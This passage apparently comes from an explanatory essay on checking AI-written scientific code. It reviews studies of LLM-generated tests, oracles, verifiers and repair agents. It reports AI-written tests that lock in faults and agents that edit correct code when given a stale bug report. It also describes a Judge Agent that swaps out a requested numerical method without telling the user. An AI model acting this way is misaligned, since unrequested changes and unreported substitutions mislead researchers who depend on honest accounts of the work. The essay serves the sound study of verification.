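### Tests that record the fault

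A tester without a description often works from the program itself. Regression tests are usually written this way. They record what a program does now so that developers notice if a later change alters it. Suppose the hydrologist's program uses backward Euler and she asks an AI tool to write regression tests for it. The tool runs the decay problem with a step of 0.1, gets 0.9091, and writes a test that requires 0.9091, so the test passes. If a colleague later corrects the program to use the averaging rule, it returns 0.9048 and the test fails, so the colleague may think the correction broke something.

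Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such a test fault-enforcing in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. To measure how common these tests are, they took 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects: SciPy, the quantum-computing toolkit Qiskit, and the data-table library pandas. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave an AI model the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and had it write tests for the changed lines. The model could revise each test for up to six rounds to make it pass on the faulty code.

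Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and the correct code. Even the small share of revealing tests overstates how well current tools do. A test that reveals a fault must fail on the faulty code, but the usual tools assume that the code is right and discard tests that fail. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests only to count them.

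After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one copy of a project, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the faults. These figures assume that a developer accepts every generated test without reading it, and the faults were small edits, not substituted methods. The tool should record a substituted method's output at least as easily, because it only has to copy whatever number the program returns.

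Charoosaei and colleagues also cite earlier work by Konstantinou and co-authors on short, self-contained functions. When AI models generated tests from faulty code, the tests' fault detection rate fell from 25% to about 14% because the tests inherited the faults.

### Where the expected answer comes from

The regression test that requires 0.9091 and a test based on the Crank–Nicolson formula are both lines of code that compare the output with a number, but they differ in what a tester could cite to defend that number. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, call this the oracle's source of authority and use it to classify 83 studies in which an AI model writes the oracle or acts as one. The table gives the number of studies for each source and applies each source to the decay program.

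| Source of authority | Studies | Expected result after one step of 0.1 | Would it reject backward Euler? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A written description | 35 | 0.9048, from the formula in the request | Yes, with a tolerance below about 0.5% |
| The code or its existing tests | 17 | 0.9091, from running the program | No |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Whatever value the model believes is right | Only if the model is right and the tolerance is tight |
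| A person's criteria | 7 | For example, "slightly less than 1" | Depends on the criteria |
| A separate program | 5 | That program's output | Only if it uses a more accurate method and the tolerance is tight |
| An earlier version | 2 | Last year's output | Only if last year's version used the right method |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needed no written description of the code. Such oracles can be used on ordinary code, which seldom has a description, but they leave little to check a verdict against when somebody doubts it. Only one study concerned scientific or numerical software.

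The studies also provide little evidence of how many faults these oracles catch. Researchers judged an oracle's quality by comparing it with a known correct oracle in 52 studies, but checked whether it detected planted faults in only 13. They reported weak or missing assertions as a problem in 38 studies and excessively strict ones in 11. Mughal and Bilal caution that these counts may not match how often the problems occur.

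Small language models often get the expected output wrong when they write tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had two of them write test inputs and expected outputs for programming-contest problems. On inputs where three accepted solutions agreed, the models' expected outputs matched them only 27.8% and 50.1% of the time. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, examined the wrong tests that GPT-4.1-nano had written for six sets of programming problems and found that 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. Today's largest models would presumably do better on both inputs and expected outputs.

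A trusted program can supply the expected output instead, but only for inputs it can handle. Liang and colleagues found that a single accepted solution often returns an answer even for inputs the problem doesn't allow. Tests based on those answers wrongly reject programs, which made one method of improving tests look 9 to 15 percentage points better than it was. Scientific programs have the same weakness. If the reference uses an explicit scheme and the time step is too long for it, its output grows without limit, and a test built from that output would reject a correct Crank–Nicolson program.

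### Running the agent again

A user without a reference can ask for the same program several times and see whether the results agree. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tests how well an agent's consistency indicates correctness, using 50 bugs from five Python projects, including the astronomy library Astropy and the symbolic-mathematics package SymPy. Four models each tried to repair every bug five times, and a repair counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run but fixed the bug in only 44% of them. It submitted five wrong repairs on 19 of the 50 bugs, compared with 33 for Llama 4, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

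If GPT-5's runs had succeeded or failed independently, each with a 44% chance of success, all five would have failed on only about three bugs. Some bugs are harder than others, just as some inputs were harder for the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A user who sees the same mistake in all five runs on a hard bug could still take the agreement for confirmation.

Within a model, the agents often made the same kind of wrong repair for a bug but wrote it differently, so Mehta's description of these repairs as nearly identical is too strong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of a model's wrong repairs for the same bug overlapped by 0.18 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.01 for repairs of unrelated bugs. Some overlap is inevitable because repairs for one bug usually change the same part of the code. A measure of similar meaning gave higher values, 0.80 to 0.91, but unrelated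 repairs also scored about 0.5 on it.

Different models shared some misunderstandings. One Astropy bug concerned a table that silently converted certain data to another type. The right repair was to remove the conversion, but Claude and GPT-5 both kept it and added a warning that it would change in the future. The published overlap implies that Llama 4 also failed consistently on 17 of the 19 bugs that GPT-5 consistently failed on. Llama 4 failed on so many bugs that chance alone would give an overlap of 12 or 13. Eight of the 50 bugs were never fixed by any model. But on 16 bugs, only one of the four models produced five wrong repairs, so a second model would often have given a different result.

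Agreement among a model's programs is stronger evidence that they are right when the model is usually right. In the finite element study, Opus 5 in SimpleAgent had a 77.1% chance of getting three attempts all right and a 3.5% chance of getting all three wrong. Even if the wrong programs always agreed with one another, three matching programs would be right about 96% of the time (77.1 / (77.1 + 3.5)). The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Luna gives about 66%. These figures apply to tasks with exact descriptions, and they measure only whether the output is right. Three programs that all use the same sound substitute for the requested method would also match.

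A hydrologist who asks an agent to find and fix an error in a correct program may get back a worse program. On ten of the bugs, Mehta applied the correct repair first and then gave the agents the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, but each model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. The exact rates may not carry over to writing a solver with newer models, because this study tested bug repair in existing code and, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, used older models than the finite element study.

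### Reading the code

Reading the code requires no expected output and can reveal a method that the output hides. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can review code this way for equations like the river's. They collected 32 short Python solvers for heat flow, waves and fluid motion, and made a broken copy of each by reversing a sign, adding a false term or disabling a step of the calculation. The broken programs ran without crashing, but their results grew without limit, oscillated or turned into "not a number".

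Each program also came in versions with its comments removed, with its variable names replaced by meaningless ones, or with false comments taken from a solver for a different equation. The models first judged from the code alone whether a program gave a physically correct solution. They could then run it and examine the results in up to six steps before judging again.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer of two models, was right 93% of the time from the code alone when it used its higher reasoning setting. Running the program added only 1.9 points, and false comments and meaningless names had little effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. With its reasoning turned off and false comments in the code, it accepted only 25% of the sound programs, even after running them.

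The older model also sometimes reached a correct verdict for the wrong reasons. When it rejected a broken program at its higher reasoning setting, it missed every real defect in 31% of cases and made a false claim about the code in 21%. In one run with its reasoning turned off, it noticed that a solver produced "not a number" but blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct, and missed the reversed sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time. An AI model graded these explanations, and a human expert who checked 20 of them agreed with it on about 90%.

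Even the newer model's own test could be misleading. In one broken wave solver, the model missed a false forcing term, ran the program, and found that the results matched its expected values. But the program already contained the false term, so the match could not show whether the term belonged there.

These results don't show whether a model would notice that a program uses a valid but cruder method than the one requested. The planted defects were gross errors in the physics, and the valid programs were textbook examples that used many different schemes. A backward Euler solver for heat flow would count as valid even if the user had requested a different scheme. The models did have to name each program's numerical method, which is closer to what the hydrologist needs, but the published scores measure validity.

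The false comments are closer to her problem, because the comments in an AI-written program may name the method she asked for while the code uses another. The comment "Crank–Nicolson step" above a backward Euler line would mislead a reader who trusts it. A careful reader could identify the method from the line alone, because dividing by 1 + *h* is backward Euler.

In another experiment, Berman and colleagues asked eight openly available models to compare a solver's code with its equation, a description in words and a table of its results, and to say whether one of the four was inconsistent with the rest. The models reported an inconsistency in 63% of cases where the code was broken and in 47% of cases where all four agreed. If one program in ten were broken, such a report would raise the probability that a program was broken only from 10% to about 13%. Reports of subtler changes, such as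 a cruder numerical scheme for the same equation, would probably be even harder to tell from false alarms.

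## How well independently supplied checks perform

The checks can also come from someone other than the agent, such as an engineer who writes rules for one kind of simulation or a researcher who has an exact solution. Several 2026 studies measured how many wrong programs such checks accepted. In each, the researchers needed another way to know which programs were wrong.

### Running, settings and results

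Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, trained a language model to write programs for OrcaFlex, a commercial package that simulates mooring lines, pipelines and cables at sea. They also built a verifier with three layers. The first compares the settings in a program's saved model file with the task, the second confirms that the simulation ran to the end, and the third recalculates the reported quantities from the saved results and compares them with a reference solution.

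To test the verifier, researchers inspected 100 of their model's programs by hand and judged 48 correct and 52 wrong. Thirty of the wrong programs didn't run.

| What the verifier checked | Wrong programs accepted (of 52) | Correct programs rejected (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the program ran | 22 | 0 |
| That it ran with the right settings | 6 | 0 |
| Raw comparison of the output with the reference | 0 | 13 |
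| All three layers, treating equivalent outputs as equal | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 22 had simulated the wrong system. In one task, two cables lower a 65-tonne load onto the seabed. The program gave the cables a diameter of 55 mm instead of 70 mm and little more than half the required stiffness. The simulation finished normally, but the load touched down 0.93 seconds too early and hit the seabed with 37% too much force. The other six had simulated the right system but reported the wrong result. One gave a force of +607 kN instead of the required −607 kN.

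A scientist can check the settings without knowing the correct answer, by comparing the request with a record of what the solver used. This check could also expose a substituted method. For example, the lowering task prescribes an implicit time-stepping scheme, and a tester could look for that setting in the saved file. But a program written from scratch usually leaves no such file, so somebody would have to read its code.

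Comparing outputs with the reference caught every wrong program, but the raw comparison also rejected 13 correct ones. Ten of these differed only in labels with no physical meaning. Two expressed the same direction with an angle on the other side of 360 degrees, and one gave a different peak time for a motion that was almost zero throughout.

False alarms like these can distort a comparison between systems. Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) describe ASCEND, a system that lets an AI agent run jobs on computing clusters. They compared how well ASCEND and an ordinary coding agent prepared job submissions, and their automatic grader scored ASCEND 10 out of 10 and the ordinary agent 6 out of 10. The grader could read a file path written out in full, as in ASCEND's submissions, but mishandled scripts that stored the path in a variable. After the researchers corrected the grader, both systems scored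 10.

The OceanCoder verifier's perfect score rests on few difficult cases. Only 22 wrong programs ran, and a verifier that missed one in eight such programs would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 22. The researchers used their own tasks, had their own model write the programs, and did the inspection themselves. The sample included 11 tasks based on real engineering projects and technical documents, but none of those programs ran, so the audit doesn't show how the verifier would treat a believable wrong result on such a task.

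A program that runs is also less likely to be right when the task is unfamiliar. In one round of the full benchmark, 91% of the programs that ran were right when the task only changed the numbers in a familiar problem, but only 22% were right when it changed the structure, for example by adding a short cable segment with different properties.

### A tolerance taken from the output

Liu and colleagues also wrote a checker for a program that solves the heat equation in two dimensions. They chose a sine-shaped hump as the starting temperature because it keeps its shape and every time step multiplies all the values by the same factor. This gives an exact answer for the equation and another for the arithmetic the computer should perform on a particular grid. A correct program differs from the equation's answer by the discretisation error and from the grid's answer only by rounding. In their runs,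 the rounding differences were at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

The checker was tested on ten defects inserted into the program and three harmless changes. It caught six of the defects at first. Three of the four misses came from faults in the set-up that inserted the defects. The fourth was a real failure of the checker, which accepted a version of the program that calculated in single precision (about seven significant digits) when the task required double precision (about sixteen).

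The checker had adjusted its tolerance to the precision of the output. A programmer might write such a rule so that one checker works for programs in both formats. The table shows how the rule fails, using an illustrative tolerance of 1,000 times the spacing between neighbouring numbers near 1.

| Format of the output | Typical error | Tolerance based on the output's format | Tolerance based on the required format |
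| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³, passes | 2 × 10⁻¹³, passes |
| Single precision | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴, passes | 2 × 10⁻¹³, fails |

The substitution made the check more lenient. It is also easy to make by accident, because PyTorch, the library behind the GPU version of this program, uses single precision by default.

An error of 10⁻⁶ is invisible on a plot and often harmless, but single precision can also cause much larger errors. Suppose a body at 300 kelvin warms by 0.00001 kelvin in each time step. Near 300, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds each new temperature back to 300. After a million steps the temperature should be 310, but the program still gives 300, which a researcher could easily mistake for a steady state.

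Liu and colleagues fixed the checker by tying the tolerance to the precision that the task required. It then rejected all ten defects and accepted the three harmless changes. Because they corrected it after seeing the miss, this result doesn't show how the checker would do on defects nobody tried. They point out that testing only correct programs would have hidden the problem.

The exact answer for the computer's arithmetic can also reveal a substituted method, because it is different for each scheme. Suppose the hydrologist tests her program on a still canal of length 1 with a mixing coefficient of 1, clean water at both ends and a sine-shaped hump of pollutant with a peak of 1. She uses 20 cells and 100 time steps of 0.001. Crank–Nicolson multiplies every concentration by (1 − *k*/2)/(1 + *k*/2) at each step, and backward Euler multiplies it by 1/(1 + *k*). These are the formulas from the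 decay problem with *k* in place of *h*. For a time step Δ*t*, a cell width Δ*x* and a mixing coefficient *D*,

*k* = 4 × (*D*Δ*t*/Δ*x*²) × sin²(πΔ*x*/2) ≈ 0.00985.

| Program | Peak at the end | Difference from the equation's solution (0.3727) | Difference from the exact Crank–Nicolson value (0.3735) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crank–Nicolson | 0.3735 | 0.20% | rounding error |
| Backward Euler | 0.3753 | 0.69% | 0.48% |

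Both programs agree with the solution of the equation to within 1%, but only the one that uses the requested method matches the Crank–Nicolson value to rounding error. This second test would also reject a sound Crank–Nicolson program that used a different formula for the mixing between cells, so she has to know exactly which scheme she asked for.

### What counted as a silent failure

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* reports the largest effect of any of these studies: silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% of 134 cases. The Judge Agent applies five checks before any code runs, including whether the units are consistent and whether the time step is stable. After the run it checks conservation laws, symmetries and physical limits. Without the Judge, 56 cases ended in a silent failure. The checks before the run reduced that number to eight, and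 adding the checks after the run reduced it to two.

A silent failure here means a result that looks right but differs from an expert's result by more than the tolerance for that problem. Of the 134 cases, the author had used 12 to design the checks, so success on those is little evidence. Twelve outside scientists supplied 72 cases they had already solved and judged the system's results against their own. The remaining 50 were inputs designed to make the system fail.

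The scientists' 72 tasks are the best evidence. The system solved 89% of them with the Judge and 53% without it. The figures for silent failures are harder to compare. The author seems to count all 34 tasks that the system failed to solve without the Judge as wrong answers. With the Judge, eight tasks were unsolved, but only one counts as a wrong answer because the system rejected five and ran out of memory on two. Running out of memory without the Judge isn't a silent failure either. The published totals also imply that the system without the Judge failed silently on only 17 of the 50 inputs designed to break it, a lower rate than on the scientists' ordinary tasks.

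The sole author founded the company that develops the system. To limit the conflict of interest, a coordinator from outside the company collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them. Three outside researchers repeated the work, but only on the 12 development problems. The author says 1.5% should be treated as a lower bound on the rate of qualitative failures.

Both remaining failures occurred at bifurcations, where a small change in conditions can send a system towards a different outcome. For example, a perfectly straight column under a growing load can buckle left or right, or in theory stay straight. All three outcomes satisfy the equations, so a check that tests only for that can't show which one would occur in a real column. The author proposes solving the problem again under slightly altered conditions and flagging large changes, but hasn't tested this.

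None of these figures measures method substitution, where the system uses a different numerical method from the one requested. The system describes each problem by its domain, equations, boundary conditions, starting conditions, required outputs and tolerance. The format is meant to work with any solver and has no required field for a numerical method. An optional section can list the basic operations a solution needs, but the single operation "evolve" covers Euler's method, Runge–Kutta and every other time-stepping method. A biologist who asked for Runge–Kutta and received Euler's method would get no warning as long as the answer met the tolerance. The Judge may also require a substitution. In a combustion problem, it rejected classical Runge–Kutta because the method becomes unstable when some reactions are far faster than others. That is sound advice, but a researcher who had asked for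 Runge–Kutta would need to be told about the change.

### Planted faults and real ones

*Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ready-made checks help an agent repair faulty scientific code. The researchers gave agents running a DeepSeek model programs that had failed the hidden tests of SciCode, a set of research programming problems. All the agents received a written description of the checks and could write their own code to carry them out. Half also received a program that performed the checks.

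Over 15 problems, the agents with the ready-made program completed 29 of 30 repairs and the others completed 26. Agents with the program did better on three problems, worse on one, and the same on 11, a split that could easily happen by chance. The group with the program used 87% more processor time for public code execution, including the checks. On another 12 problems, each group completed 13 of 24 repairs. The largest gain, from 3 to 7 repairs out of 10, was on five problems that the researchers had already used to develop their checks.

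All 15 starting programs in the study were wrong, but the checks flagged only three. For seven of the problems, the researchers had first tried the checks on accepted programs and on programs with planted faults. These checks passed all the accepted programs and caught all seven planted faults, but they flagged only one of the seven starting programs.

| Programs for the seven problems | Checks reported a violation |
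| --- | --- |
| Seven planted faults | 7 of 7 |
| Seven starting programs that had failed the hidden tests | 1 of 7 |

The researchers had designed each planted fault to break one of the relations they were checking, but most of the real mistakes were elsewhere. In one of the other eight problems, a molecular simulation, the starting program passed all five checks. Agents with the ready-made program repaired the starting program both times. They investigated with their own code and changed how particles cross the edge of the simulated box and how the program calculates pressure, neither of which the checks had identified as a problem.

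Several checks can all miss the same fault. Ning and colleagues deliberately reversed the direction of a rotation in a program, and it still passed checks that a zero rotation changes nothing, that a rotation followed by its inverse returns the original, and that rotation preserves lengths. For example, when the faulty program turns a right-pointing arrow 90 degrees anticlockwise, the arrow points down instead of up, but it has the right length and turning it back restores the original. The researchers found the error with a check that reconstructed a field from its rotated parts, which works only if the direction is right.

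The Judge's checks also had no reference answer, but they did far better, stopping 54 of 56 silent failures. The two sets of failures probably differed. Many of the Judge's cases involved unstable schemes or the wrong equations, which often violate a general rule. The SciCode programs solved problems with many small steps, and one wrong step may not violate any of the few relations the researchers checked. The hydrologist cannot infer from either rate how often her own checks would miss a substitute.

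### Problems with no trusted answer

The researchers could count these misses because they could compare the output with checked OrcaFlex solutions, an exact formula, the scientists' earlier results, or hidden tests. A reference is a weaker check on a method that was chosen to match it. In another ASCEND case, an agent reproduced the accuracy scores of a published weather model, but the original paper didn't specify whether to smooth the observations as well as the forecasts. The agent tried three versions and kept the one that best matched the published graph. The final scores agreed with the graph to within about 2%, but Liu and colleagues note that this can't confirm the choice, because the agent had used the graph to make it.

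Requiring two versions of a program to agree exactly can reveal errors without any trusted answer. Liu and colleagues had an agent speed up r.avaflow, a published program that simulates landslides and similar flows, by dividing the work among several processors. They required the new version's output to match the old one's bit for bit. When small differences appeared, the agent traced them to two faults in the original, which had never crashed and whose output had looked plausible. One fault made the program use values it had never set, so it sometimes read leftover data from memory and erased cells at the front of the flow. In a full-size run, the faulty program had 13% fewer wet cells after two simulated minutes, and flow heights differed by up to 33 metres in places after thirty.

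On a smaller test case, however, the faulty program's output matched the repaired version's exactly. Identical output also can't reveal a cruder method.

The hydrologist can also use the still canal to check the time-stepping formula, and a separate tester can work from her written request. To test the code for the river's bends and varying depth, she can choose any smooth pattern of concentration, calculate what source of pollutant would produce it, and add that source to the program. That pattern is then the right answer, so she can check whether the program's error shrinks at the expected rate. She should keep the pattern from the agent that writes the program, since agents have recovered such formulas from a problem's data.

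She has no such answer for the real spill. Unlike the smooth test pattern, the spill has a sharp edge, and the measured flow may be rougher than anything she tested. She can still halve the steps and see whether the forecast settles, but she has to assume that the program uses the same method on the river as it did in her tests. She could check that directly by reading the code or a record of the settings used in the actual run.
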